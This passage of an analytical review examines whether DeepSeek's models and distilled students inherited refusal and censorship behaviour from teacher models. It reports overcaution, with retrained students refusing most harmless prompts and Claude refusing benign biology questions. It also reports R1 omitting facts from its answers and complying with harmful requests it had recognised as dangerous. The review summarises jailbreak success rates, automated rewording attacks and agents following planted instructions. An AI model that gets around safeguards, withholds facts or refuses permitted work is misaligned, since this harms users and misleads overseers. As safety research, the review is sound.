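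*SafeChain* ranks the student between Meta's untuned and tuned models on safety. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare pairs of responses to 350 prompts they selected with the help of the safety classifier. The student's response was safer in 76.6% of comparisons with the Llama 3.1 70B base model. Compared with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, it was safer in 32.3% and less safe in 45.7%. Most of Meta's safety training therefore appears to have survived fine-tuning on 800,000 examples with no safety stage afterwards. Anthropic's prediction that distilled models lose their protections entirely does not describe this case well, although Anthropic was concerned with the teacher's safeguards and these were the student's.

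### Refusals in Chinese

In Chinese, the same student refused risky questions more often than its starting model. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, tested all six students for the telecommunications company China Unicom. They used CHiSafetyBench, a Chinese benchmark that measures how often a model refuses risky questions, gives responsible guidance and produces harmful answers. The Llama 70B student refused 55.1% of the questions, up from 52.5% for its starting model, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 6.9% to 3.5%. The researchers suggest that Llama had seen little Chinese text and benefited from the Chinese examples in DeepSeek's data.

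For the other five students, the study's comparison is less direct than it appears. Zhang, Lei and colleagues treat the Instruct version of each Qwen or Llama model as the student's starting point, but DeepSeek started these five from base models. Their "before" figures therefore come from related models that Alibaba or Meta had trained as assistants. The averages below cover all six pairs.

| Average on CHiSafetyBench | Instruct versions | Students |
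|---|---|---|
| Risky questions refused | 60.7% | 59.4% |
| Responsible answers | 55.6% | 50.7% |
| Harmful answers | 5.6% | 3.1% |
| Correct identification of risky content | 76.2% | 74.0% |

Zhang, Lei and colleagues interpret the lower refusal rate as damage caused by distillation, but the results for five of the six models may show something closer to the opposite. These five students came within about a percentage point of models whose developers had trained them to refuse, even though the students had not had that training. The Qwen 32B student refused 62.9% of the questions and its Instruct counterpart 63.7%. Either the examples from V3's fine-tuning set taught the students to refuse in Chinese, or the Qwen and Llama base models already did so. Testing the base models on the same questions would distinguish the two explanations, but neither this study nor *SafeChain* tested the base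 models of these five students that way.

The students were weakest on discrimination. All six refused fewer questions about it than the corresponding Instruct models (20% to 28%, compared with 26% to 33%). They refused 81% to 89% of questions that the benchmark classes as violating values, a category that includes the promotion of terrorism and violence. DeepSeek's examples may have covered that category much better than discrimination.

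### Political refusals that barely passed

R1 avoids many political questions about China even when researchers run its published weights themselves. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) used this avoidance to test what the distilled models had inherited from R1. They gathered questions on 96 sensitive subjects from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, and removed any that GPT-4o, OpenAI's o3-mini or a Llama model treated as unsafe. From the rest they kept the 10,030 that R1 avoided. R1 answered 97.3% of these with a stock statement favourable to China and refused the others outright.

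The students avoided almost none of the same questions, from 0.15% for the Llama 70B student to 0.30% for the Qwen 32B student, or about 15 to 30 questions each. QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model that is not one of R1's students, clearly refused 13 questions. V3 avoided 13.4% of them. Because the researchers chose the questions based on how R1 reacted to them, none of these figures is a general rate of political refusal, but R1 and its students still responded very differently to the same questions.

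The students could easily have learned this behaviour. In a controlled experiment, Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus a few of R1's evasive answers about Taiwan. With ten added examples, the model avoided 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and with thirty it avoided 95.5%. When the ten examples all used the same one-sentence refusal instead, it avoided 98.5%. The added examples hardly changed the model's scores on mathematics and science tests, but they also made it more evasive on other political subjects.

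Ten examples were about 1% of that training set, and 1% of DeepSeek's set would be about 8,000. DeepSeek's data must have contained far fewer than 8,000 political evasions if the share of examples matters, and may have contained only a handful if the absolute number matters.

This also suggests when R1 learned its own political refusals. DeepSeek reports fine-tuning R1 on the same examples as the students, so if the students learned almost no evasion from them, R1 probably learned most of it later, in its final reinforcement learning. This is more plausible if R1 already had some tendency to evade before that stage. If it avoided each question 13.4% of the time, as V3 did, about 90% of questions would have at least one evasion among their 16 sampled answers, which training could then reinforce. At the students' highest rate of 0.3%, only about 5% of questions would. Other possible explanations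 are that DeepSeek used slightly different data for R1, or that R1's base model responded more strongly to the same few examples.

In the rare cases where a student refused, it could repeat R1 word for word. When asked about Tiananmen Square, one student introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1, then apologised in the same two sentences that R1 uses, ending by describing itself as an assistant built to be "helpful and harmless". Stock wording can therefore identify a teacher, though it does not always pass to the student. The phrase resembles Claude's description of itself, but DeepSeek uses the same two terms for its own reward models, and R1 used the phrase here to refuse a question that the American models in the study did not treat as unsafe.

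The distilled models refused a fair share of harmful requests, though fewer than a well-trained assistant would. Those refusals could have come from several sources, including web text, Meta's safety training and V3's examples. Evasive answers about Chinese politics have fewer possible sources, so they are a better marker of what came from DeepSeek, and almost none of them passed to the distilled models.

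### Restoring refusals with R1's own answers

The students refused weakly because of their training data, since they quickly learned to refuse when researchers gave them suitable examples. In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) noticed that R1 often identified the danger in a request while reasoning and then complied anyway. They gave R1 harmful requests and jailbreaks, told it to refuse clearly whenever it saw an obvious risk, and kept only the explicit refusals. They then fine-tuned five of the students once on the remaining 15,000 examples.

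They had first considered giving R1 detailed safety policies. But its reasoning sometimes got around these by assigning a dangerous request to a category with looser rules, so they chose the simpler instruction.

The table shows how often the students refused before and after this training. The first two columns of results come from XSTest, which pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones that sound similar. The last column uses harmful prompts that real users sent to ChatGPT.

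| Student | Harmful prompts (XSTest) | Harmless prompts (XSTest) | Harmful prompts from users (WildChat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 35.5% → 85.5% | 18.0% → 72.0% | 78.2% → 92.4% |
| Qwen 7B | 35.5% → 98.0% | 8.4% → 88.8% | 63.6% → 88.0% |
| Llama 8B | 24.5% → 87.0% | 6.8% → 35.6% | 53.2% → 79.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 24.5% → 87.0% | 4.8% → 23.6% | 51.4% → 73.2% |
| Qwen 32B | 26.5% → 81.0% | 4.8% → 18.8% | 49.6% → 67.8% |

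A 7B model went from refusing one in twelve harmless prompts to refusing nearly nine in ten, so it is hard to accept Zhang, Zeng and colleagues' description of the rise in such refusals as slight. The two smallest students, both built on mathematics models, seem to have learned to react to alarming words. The three larger ones were better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones but still refused between 19% and 36% of the harmless ones. The students kept their reasoning ability, with no student's average over five general tests falling by more than 0.2 points.

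The retrained students remained more vulnerable to jailbreaks than to plain requests. On StrongReject's scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score means more harmful compliance, the Qwen 32B student's score fell from 0.25 to 0.00 on plain requests and from 0.73 to 0.27 under one automated jailbreak method.

China Unicom's researchers had a similar result with about 50,000 examples of safety instructions and reasoning. The students' average refusal rate on CHiSafetyBench rose from 59.4% to 66.9%, which was higher than the Instruct versions' rate.

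Even if a teacher model seldom refuses, a developer can therefore get good refusals from it by asking for them directly. This would also work with a stronger teacher such as Claude, which would refuse many of the requests without special instructions.

### Implications for a Western teacher

DeepSeek trained these students on text alone, as it would have to when distilling a closed Western model. Most of the text was about mathematics and code, and most of it was written by models built on a different family of base models than the students. The students became strong at reasoning, with the 32B model solving 72.6% of the problems in a difficult school mathematics competition, but they acquired very little of R1's most distinctive refusal behaviour. A DeepSeek model trained on Claude's reasoning could likewise have gained skill but almost none of Claude's refusals.

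The evidence would be stronger if the finished R1 had written all the examples. An intermediate version wrote the reasoning, and R1's political evasions may be missing from the distilled models because that version lacked them. Western companies, by contrast, sell access to models that have completed safety training, so even an incidental collection of their answers would probably include some refusals.

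In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 without its filter also refused less often than GPT-4o, flatly refusing 5.6% of sensitive questions compared with 17.1%. DeepSeek's models could have learned more refusals from GPT-4o's answers than from R1's answers to the same prompts. The distilled models' low safety scores therefore do not imply that a Western teacher's refusals would also fail to transfer.

The Llama 70B student shows another way Western safety behaviour can enter a DeepSeek model. Meta trained the student's starting model to refuse, and DeepSeek obtained that training by downloading the weights. If the student refuses in Meta's phrasing, that is not evidence that DeepSeek collected answers from another company's model. V3 and R1 cannot have inherited refusals this way, because DeepSeek trained their base model itself.

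The students were also trained without R1's later safety reward, so they are evidence only about the effect of the fine-tuning examples. They date from January 2025, and a model distilled from V4 would have a teacher that was trained differently.

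## Outside tests of what DeepSeek's models refuse

If DeepSeek's models learned to refuse from GPT or Claude, their refusals should somewhat resemble theirs. Anyone can check this by giving the models the same requests and comparing what they decline. Four predictions follow from copying, though each could also come true for another reason.

| Prediction | Why copying would produce it | What else could produce it |
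|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's models refuse the same requests as the teacher | The student imitates the teacher's decisions | Most developers forbid the same obvious harms |
| They refuse in similar words and for similar reasons | The student imitates the teacher's text | Stock apologies are common on the web |
| They refuse the same harmless requests by mistake | The student copies errors along with everything else | Some words alarm most models |
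| They resist jailbreaks less well than the teacher | Imitation mainly trains the opening words of a refusal | The developer did little safety training of its own |

Refusal rates alone can't test the first prediction, because two models that each refuse half of a set of requests may refuse the same half or opposite halves. Testing it requires comparing the models request by request, but most outside tests of DeepSeek report only totals.

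### Requests without a jailbreak

DeepSeek's recent models refuse blatantly harmful requests about as reliably as Western models. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), an evaluation by the research organisation FAR.AI, tested V4-Pro with requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused all of them when they were plainly worded.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, compared eight models on 58 ordinary harmful requests, on subjects such as hacking and illegal goods. DeepSeek's model, whose version they do not state, refused all of them, as did GPT-5.5 and the three other Chinese companies' models. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 98%. Agreement between two models on these requests is not evidence that one was trained on the other's outputs, because nearly every model refused nearly all of them. On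 58 requests for help with authoritarian politics, such as rigging an election, DeepSeek's model refused 79%, Claude 88%, GPT-5.5 90% and GPT-4o 60%. The gap between DeepSeek and Claude is about five requests and could be chance.

Requests that models handle differently are more informative. In *DeflectBench*, Kanke (2026) asked four models to dodge a claim by attacking the speaker, pointing to someone else's wrongdoing or changing the subject. Kanke combined 80 claims with 15 prompts and sampled each combination five times, which gave about 6,000 answers per model. The middle two columns of the table can overlap.

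| Model | Refused | Complied with heavy disclaimers | Complied and named the trick | Complied with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.3% | 24.6% | 51.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 1.7% | 33.0% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.3% | 3.6% | 19.3% | 79.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 31.4% | 68.9% |

In Kanke's tests, when the prompt named a manipulative trick and mentioned a political campaign, Claude refused 85% of the time, GPT-5.5 always refused, and V4-Pro almost never did. V4-Pro had evidently not acquired the other two models' tendency to refuse to help with manipulation. However, if V4 was trained on a Western model's outputs, that model was probably older than the versions Kanke tested and may have refused less often.

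Kanke also compared the refusals request by request and found a correlation of 0.68 between Claude's and GPT-5.5's refusal rates, while no other pair of models exceeded 0.13. V4-Pro's low correlations are little evidence either way, because a model that refuses about 18 times in 6,000 has almost no refusals to correlate. The correlation between Claude and GPT-5.5 shows that models from rival companies can share many refusals without any known distillation between them, so a similar correlation between a DeepSeek model and Claude would not be enough to show copying.

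#### Mistakes on harmless requests

Claude models often refuse benign prompts about biological research, an unusual mistake that could serve as a marker of distillation. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on prompts about biological research, with 180 answers per model. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.2% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 80.6%. Opus refused 91.7% of the prompts that the researchers classed as benign. DeepSeek's R1 refused none of the prompts in their original form, and between 4% and 31% when the researchers framed them in four other ways. Mistral's and Amazon's models also refused almost none of the prompts in their original form.

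R1 came out more than a year before Opus 4.7 and cannot have learned from it, so this difference is not evidence against copying. If a later DeepSeek model, trained after Opus 4.7's release, began to refuse harmless biology questions, that would be better evidence of copying, because few developers would choose to add such a flaw.

#### Wording

Researchers have paid less attention to the wording of refusals than to their number. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a scheme for recording the reason a model gives for refusing: a lack of ability, its developer's rules or the wrongness of the request. The scheme also records features such as an apology, a moral judgement or an offer of other help. Two people who applied it to 100 answers agreed completely on the reasons.

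The researchers then used GPT-5.5 to classify 3,200 answers from 16 models and found that most models usually gave ethical reasons. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Alibaba, so the main comparison leaves out DeepSeek. But it includes GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which American security agencies list among the models that DeepSeek targeted. Researchers could put the same 200 requests to V3.2 and check whether its reasons for refusing match Claude's more closely than other models'. A habit of giving certain reasons would be much harder to filter out of training data than Claude's name.

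### Jailbreaks

The most widely quoted results come from jailbreak tests of R1 and are now mainly of historical interest. In early 2025, Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania used an automated jailbreak on 50 harmful prompts from HarmBench, and R1 complied with all of them. With so few prompts, the jailbreak's true success rate could have been as low as about 93%.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a broader comparison in September 2025. It tested R1, the updated R1-0528 and V3.1 against GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models but complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8%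 for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

NIST's later *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, covers only capability and cost, so it does not update these results. No government institute appears to have published refusal results for V4.1-Flash either, so the evidence on recent models comes mostly from academic and non-profit groups.

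Struppek and colleagues found that V4-Pro refused every harmful request made plainly, but three different jailbreaks each succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every subject they tested. One of these had circulated on social media for use against V3.2 and worked on V4-Pro unchanged. This suggests that DeepSeek carried over V3.2's safety behaviour or trained both models in much the same way. If the same jailbreak also worked on GPT or Claude but not on unrelated models, that could be evidence of a Western teacher, but the researchers did not test this.

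DeepSeek's models sometimes do better than Western ones on safety tests. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) used V3.2 to plan for an agent that acts on physical objects, and tried to jailbreak it. Without external safeguards, 41.9% of the malicious instructions led to the harmful outcome, compared with 47.7% when GPT-4o did the planning. Some attacks may have failed because of bad planning rather than refusal.

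Liu and colleagues also measured how often rewording a request could overcome a refusal. They used 144 requests, in three languages, for help with authoritarian politics. Whenever a model refused, a program reworded the request up to 64 times while keeping its aim. The table gives the share of refusals overcome this way. The researchers call these results preliminary.

| Model | English | French | Chinese |
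|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (version not stated) | 87.5% | 26.6% | 57.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.3% | 17.6% | 31.9% |
| GPT-4o | 81.4% | 73.9% | 91.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15.6% | 34.6% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.6% | 70.7% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 67.6% | 50.7% | 38.5% |

In English, DeepSeek's model resisted jailbreaks far less well than Claude but only slightly less well than GPT-4o. The prediction that a copy resists jailbreaks less well than its teacher therefore looks correct if the teacher was Claude, but barely holds if it was GPT-4o. The results in other languages also fit poorly with GPT-4o as the teacher. Jailbreaks were much less effective against DeepSeek's model in French than in English, and none of the four Western models showed a similar drop. A model trained on GPT-4o's outputs might have been expected to share more of GPT-4o's weakness in Chinese and French, although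 DeepSeek's later training could have changed this.

#### Two explanations for weak refusals

DeepSeek's models may resist jailbreaks poorly because they were trained on copied refusals and learned little beyond the opening words, or because DeepSeek wrote its own safety examples but used too few. DeepSeek's account of R1, in which a safety reward applied only in the last 400 training steps, fits the second explanation well.

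In controlled experiments, Shang and colleagues found that copied refusals were about as fragile as those learned from ordinary safety examples, so fragility does not distinguish the two. The 94% and 98% figures are strong evidence that DeepSeek's safeguards are easy to get around, but very weak evidence about whether the company copied them.

### Filters on both sides

Some comparisons compare DeepSeek's model alone with a Western company's whole service. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models' weights locally rather than using the developers' interfaces. CAISI could do this with DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, but OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the weights of GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. CAISI must have reached those two through a hosted service, where separate filters may have blocked some requests. Part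 of the gap between 94% and 8% could therefore come from filters that a student model would not learn.

Such filters can account for many refusals. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) put 7,664 prompts, most of them harmless, to Claude Opus 5. A classifier that screens requests before they reach the model blocked 794, and the model itself refused 790. Of the blocked prompts, 517 came from the set that outside researchers had labelled benign. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had no requests blocked this way.

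When a filter blocks a request to Opus 5, there is no written refusal for another model to learn from. A company that collected Opus 5's answers could therefore copy at most about half of the refusals that Opus 5's customers experience. A researcher who counted every block as a refusal would also underestimate how closely a model trained on those answers resembled Opus 5 without its filter.

DeepSeek's filter stopped most jailbreaks of R1 in the company's tests. Yet when Struppek and colleagues sent their jailbreaks to V4-Pro through DeepSeek's official API, nearly all succeeded. The attacks may have defeated a similar filter, but the API more likely had none, since DeepSeek describes safety as a function that works with the model in its app. App users may therefore see many more refusals than programmers who send the same requests to the paid API.

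### Refusals about Chinese politics

DeepSeek's models also refuse or evade political questions that Western models usually answer. To identify these cases, Naseh and colleagues distinguish "global censorship", refusals that most companies' models share, from "local censorship", refusals particular to one developer. They found that OpenAI's o3-mini refused about 83% of an existing set of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, many of which were unsafe in themselves. Researchers who used this set unfiltered could have mistaken ordinary safety refusals for Chinese censorship.

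Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by writing 216 lawful, peaceful requests from an ordinary citizen. Half involved organising other people, for example in a petition or a strike, and half involved only research and writing. Half supported a government policy and half opposed it. Each request had three versions, set in China, in a foreign democracy or in invented towns, with almost every other word the same.

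DeepSeek's model refused 90.3% of the requests set in China and 11.1% of those set in a foreign democracy. The four American models refused an average of 22.9% and 0%, respectively. A model trained on American models' outputs could therefore have learned to refuse requests set in China somewhat more often, but probably not to the extent that DeepSeek's model does. Across all settings, the American models refused 15.0% of requests to organise people and 0.5% of requests to write something, while DeepSeek's model refused both kinds about equally often. GPT and Claude almost never refuse to help with a newspaper article on pension reform, so it is hard to see how a model could learn to refuse such a request from them.

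The behaviour also differs from that of other Chinese companies' models. Requests to organise people raised the refusal rates of Doubao, Qwen and Kimi by 19 to 49 percentage points. DeepSeek's model could tell these requests from others, and classified at least 97% correctly when asked to. But it refused about 35% of the requests that it had classified as not mobilising anyone. That figure is provisional, because it combines classifications made in Chinese with refusals in English.

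#### Chinese and English

DeepSeek's political answers change with the language of the question. When Naseh and colleagues translated the questions that R1 had avoided in English, R1 avoided 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* describes R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested by December 2025. When questioned in Chinese, R1-0528 agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points.

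Counting only refusals can understate how differently models treat requests about China and requests about foreign countries. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the four Chinese models refused requests about China more often, by 62 percentage points in English but only 18 in Chinese. The gap was smaller in Chinese partly because the models more often gave a heavily qualified answer or directed the user to official channels without openly refusing. Such replies made up 23% of the political answers in Chinese and 2% in English.

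A similar pattern appears outside refusals. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) had models rate how acceptable people's conduct was in different scenarios. DeepSeek's ratings differed most from those of Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok on scenarios about institutions in Mandarin. The gap was smaller for other scenarios in Mandarin and for the same scenarios in English. The study attributes this to political moderation of subjects such as corruption. Refusals copied from a Western model would not obviously produce such a specific difference.

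DeepSeek's distilled models avoided almost none of Naseh and colleagues' questions in English, but *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version often gave propaganda in Chinese. Human reviewers examined 32 of its answers to sensitive questions and classed 78% as propaganda, none as accurate and none as refusals. The model may not have learned this from DeepSeek, because Alibaba's own Qwen2.5 7B gave propaganda in 94% of its answers.

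#### Information missing from the answer

R1 often avoids political questions by skipping its reasoning. Naseh and colleagues report that in these cases it leaves the reasoning section empty and immediately gives a stock statement or a refusal. When they induced R1 to begin reasoning, it fully answered 97.9% of the questions it had previously avoided. R1 could therefore still discuss these subjects, although some of the recovered answers may have contained errors.

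In other cases R1 does reason, but leaves part of the result out of its reply. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared DeepSeek's written reasoning with its final answers to sensitive questions. The audit found that the answers left out facts, including some related to government transparency, that the reasoning could help to recover. A tester who reads only the answer might count it as helpful because it does not look like a refusal.

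R1's reasoning can also follow the official position from the start. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty. R1 failed all ten in both Chinese and English, and its reasoning mentioned needing to convey the One China principle accurately. The earlier DeepSeek Chat had passed five in Chinese. The study concludes that better reasoning came with more thorough censorship, but two models and ten questions are too few to establish that.

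Frank shows that such small tests can mislead. With eight questions on sensitive Chinese subjects and eight matching questions on Western ones, the March 2025 version of V3 appeared to censor the Chinese subjects 75 percentage points more often. With 32 questions of each kind, the gap was −3 points. V3.1 had a moderate gap, between 10 and 20 points, in the larger test, while the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all within 10 points of zero.

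*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that DeepSeek outright refused about 2.5% of English prompts and 2.7% of Chinese prompts on a broad range of social issues between July and September 2025. The refusals were concentrated on sensitive Chinese topics. In English these were mainly freedom of speech and liberalism in China, and in Chinese they were mainly the persecution of intellectuals and suffering under communist rule.

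#### A source other than the alleged teachers

These political refusals are less likely to come from a Western model than any other behaviour that outsiders have measured. GPT and Claude generally answer the questions that R1 avoids, and R1's stock replies repeat the Chinese government's positions. DeepSeek also has a legal reason to train its models this way. Liu and colleagues note that Chinese rules require companies that offer generative AI to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability.

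DeepSeek's staff may not have written every evasive answer. If Anthropic's account is right, Claude supplied some "censorship-safe" wording for subjects that DeepSeek had chosen. Some of the behaviour may also come from Chinese state media in the training data. Frank found a gap of 38 points between Chinese and Western subjects in Amazon's Nova, an American model, and suggests that its training data may be responsible. Nova's gap was larger than V3.1's, so a model can evidently show this pattern even if its developer is not subject to Chinese censorship rules.

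Researchers have also looked for a separation between political and safety refusals inside the models. Frank calculated a political direction, which is the average difference between a model's internal states on sensitive questions and on matched controls:

$$v_{\text{pol}} = \bar{h}_{\text{sensitive}} - \bar{h}_{\text{control}}.$$

A safety direction $v_{\text{safe}}$ came from harmful and harmless requests in the same way. The cosine of the angle between the two is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular:

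$$\cos\phi = \frac{v_{\text{pol}} \cdot v_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert v_{\text{pol}} \rVert \, \lVert v_{\text{safe}} \rVert}.$$

In the 7B distilled model, the cosine stayed between −0.03 and 0.06 at every depth Frank measured. Removing the political direction from the model's internal states ended its political refusals. This shows that the model can lose one kind of refusal without an obvious effect on the other.

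The near-zero cosine is weaker evidence that the two kinds of refusal came from different sources. Random directions in this model's 3,584-dimensional internal state are also nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini also had a cosine near zero, although Microsoft presumably did not train it to follow Chinese political rules.

Frank's behavioural test is more useful for distinguishing political refusals from general safety refusals. Its questions ranged from neutral to provocative. Some Chinese models refused even a neutral question about what happened at Tiananmen Square, while Phi-4-mini refused only hostile wordings. A refusal that depends on the subject rather than the wording is more likely to be political.

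### A comparison that could identify a teacher

To find out whether DeepSeek copied its ordinary safety refusals, researchers would need to measure how closely they follow the alleged teacher's, beyond what they share with other models. One way is to ask a student $S$, an alleged teacher $T$ and a control model $C$ the same requests many times and record how often each refuses. The control should be a model that the student cannot have copied, such as one released later. With $r$ for the correlation between two models' refusal rates across the requests, the partial correlation is

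$$r_{ST \cdot C} = \frac{r_{ST} - r_{SC}\, r_{TC}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{SC}^2)(1 - r_{TC}^2)}}.$$

Suppose the teacher and the control correlate at 0.68, as Claude and GPT-5.5 did in Kanke's test, and the student and the control correlate at 0.55. If the student and the teacher correlate at 0.40, their partial correlation is only about 0.04, so nearly all of their similarity is common to models in general. If they correlate at 0.60, the partial correlation is about 0.37, which would suggest a closer connection. Researchers would want several control models, since one might happen to resemble the student or the teacher.

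The best requests for this test are ones on which models disagree. Researchers would also have to count the teacher's written refusals separately from blocked requests and compare the reasons the models give. They should try the method on students whose teachers are known, such as Llama and Qwen models trained on o1-mini's refusals, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. If the method failed to identify o1-mini as the teacher, a negative result for DeepSeek would be only weak evidence against distillation.

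Comparing the models' internals is unlikely to replace this test. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses internal refusal patterns to identify the model from which another was built, even after fine-tuning or merging. The method needs both models' weights, which rules out Claude and most GPT models. Because the fingerprint survives fine-tuning, it would probably also identify V3 as DeepSeek's own model even if the company had fine-tuned it on thousands of Claude's refusals.

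Outside testers are also limited in which models they can compare, because companies withdraw old ones. Li, Wang and colleagues needed Anthropic's permission to use Claude Opus 3. The GPT-4 versions whose outputs could have been used to train the original V3 may soon be equally hard to obtain, and only OpenAI could then compare them with V3. It would be more practical for outsiders to compare V4.1-Flash's September and October releases with GPT-6 Astra, and anything the two releases share would not affect the difference between their results.

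No published study appears to have made this comparison in full. Kanke's study comes closest, but it covers one narrow subject on which V4-Pro hardly ever refuses. Liu and colleagues have already collected answers from DeepSeek, GPT and Claude models to the same harmful requests, so a first attempt would not require new tests.

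## What copied refusals can show about DeepSeek's intentions

Even a complete account of where DeepSeek's refusals came from would not establish what the company intended. DeepSeek could have copied the refusals because it thought they were wise, or left them in its training data because nobody noticed them, and the model would behave the same way in either case.

A company's intention here means what the people in charge of a model decided and why. Outsiders can look for evidence of what those people chose, paid for, kept or removed. This evidence may show that DeepSeek wanted its models to refuse requests about bombs, but not whether it was worried about victims or regulators.

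A model's behaviour is weaker evidence of DeepSeek's intentions, because some of it is accidental. R1 once named OpenAI as its creator, which DeepSeek is unlikely to have wanted. The behaviour may also reflect another company's decision. In September 2025, Huawei introduced DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of R1 that blocks harmful and politically sensitive content, according to Business Today's *DeepSeek R1 Safe AI model launched by Huawei with focus on safety* (2025). The added refusals are evidence of Huawei's intentions, although the model has DeepSeek's name.

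### Two calculations with invented numbers

If a model would probably have refused whether or not its developer wanted it to, its refusal is weak evidence of what the developer wanted. Bayes' rule can quantify how weak, as it did for V3's claims to be ChatGPT.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose we think it 50% likely that a developer wanted refusals, and then see its model decline a request in ChatGPT's style. Of developers who wanted refusals, 90% release a model that does this. Of those who did not, 75% also do, because their models learned the habit from web text or from copied answers that nobody filtered. Since we considered the two kinds of developer equally likely at the start, the probability that this one wanted refusals rises only to 90/(90 + 75), or about 55%.

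Suppose we learn instead that the developer built a reward model for safety, as DeepSeek did for R1. If 60% of developers who wanted refusals build one and 5% of the others do, the probability that this developer wanted refusals rises to 30/(30 + 2.5), or about 92%. A safety reward model is unlikely to enter training by accident, since someone has to collect the prompts, get the answers labelled and decide how much weight to give the reward.

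Many copied refusals are not much stronger evidence of the developer's intentions than one. In the example, one refusal is 1.2 times as likely if the developer wanted refusals as if it did not. Ten independent refusals would be about 6.2 times as likely, but the refusals are not independent if one batch of copied answers taught the model to refuse, because that batch explains all ten.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that 75% of developers who did not want refusals would still end up with a model that refuses. If that share were only 30%, a single refusal would raise the probability that DeepSeek wanted refusals to 75%. The true share is unknown, but DeepSeek's distilled models show that some refusals appear without a separate safety stage. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, the five that DeepSeek built on base models responded safely to between 19% and 51% of plain harmful requests.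 Some of those safe responses may have come from refusals that DeepSeek deliberately wrote for V3, so these rates are only a rough guide to the true share.

### Keeping refusals and choosing a teacher

Copied refusals are only weak evidence of a developer's aims. A student model imitates its teacher's lists, tone and apologies together, so a developer who wanted only the mathematics may get the rest as well. But a developer who dislikes refusals can delete them, so developers who wanted refusals should be at least slightly more likely to release a model with copied ones than developers who did not.

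An opposing argument is that DeepSeek chose to keep the refusals, since it could have filtered them out. A program can find most stock apologies in a dataset within minutes. DeepSeek also measured how often V3 and R1 refused and published the results in 2025, so it knew about the behaviour by then. If it objected to those refusals, it could have trained later models to give fewer.

If copied refusals caused DeepSeek no trouble, leaving them in place is only weak evidence that it wanted them. Keeping them despite problems such as customer complaints would be stronger evidence. It would also be informative if DeepSeek had gone through a teacher model's refusals, kept those about weapons and deleted those about harmless biology questions, because someone would have had to judge which were worth having. DeepSeek has not published any record of such a selection.

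A third argument is that DeepSeek may have chosen a cautious teacher model on purpose. A company could reasonably decide that OpenAI or Anthropic had thought harder about dangerous requests and adopt their judgement, in which case the copied refusals would be fully intended. DeepSeek relied on an American model's judgement in at least one published case, when it used GPT-4o to decide whether answers in its safety tests were safe.

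If DeepSeek had deliberately left safety training to Western models, there should be signs such as large numbers of dangerous prompts or grading rubrics about safety. Anthropic's list of DeepSeek's targets includes neither, though Anthropic did not publish the rubrics. American security agencies say that DeepSeek targeted xAI's Grok 4 as well as Claude and GPT models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine AI companies, gave xAI an F for current harms, Anthropic a B- and OpenAI a C. A developer looking for cautious models to copy would have had little reason to include Grok. Still, DeepSeek could have used one model for safety and others for skills.

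### Refusals required by Chinese rules

Chinese law gives every company with a public chatbot a reason to make it refuse some requests, whether or not its managers think those requests are dangerous. Interim measures from July 2023 require developers to register public chatbots and image generators with the government. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter, compares the process to licensing and counts 302 registered systems by the end of 2024. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* explains that providers are expected to assess the safety of their service and submit a report when they register. Penalties under China's national rules for digital services can include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, suspension of the service and removal from app stores.

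A national standard, in force since November 1, 2025, describes how to test a model. Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) sets these minimum question banks, samples and results:

| What testers measure | Question bank | Sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
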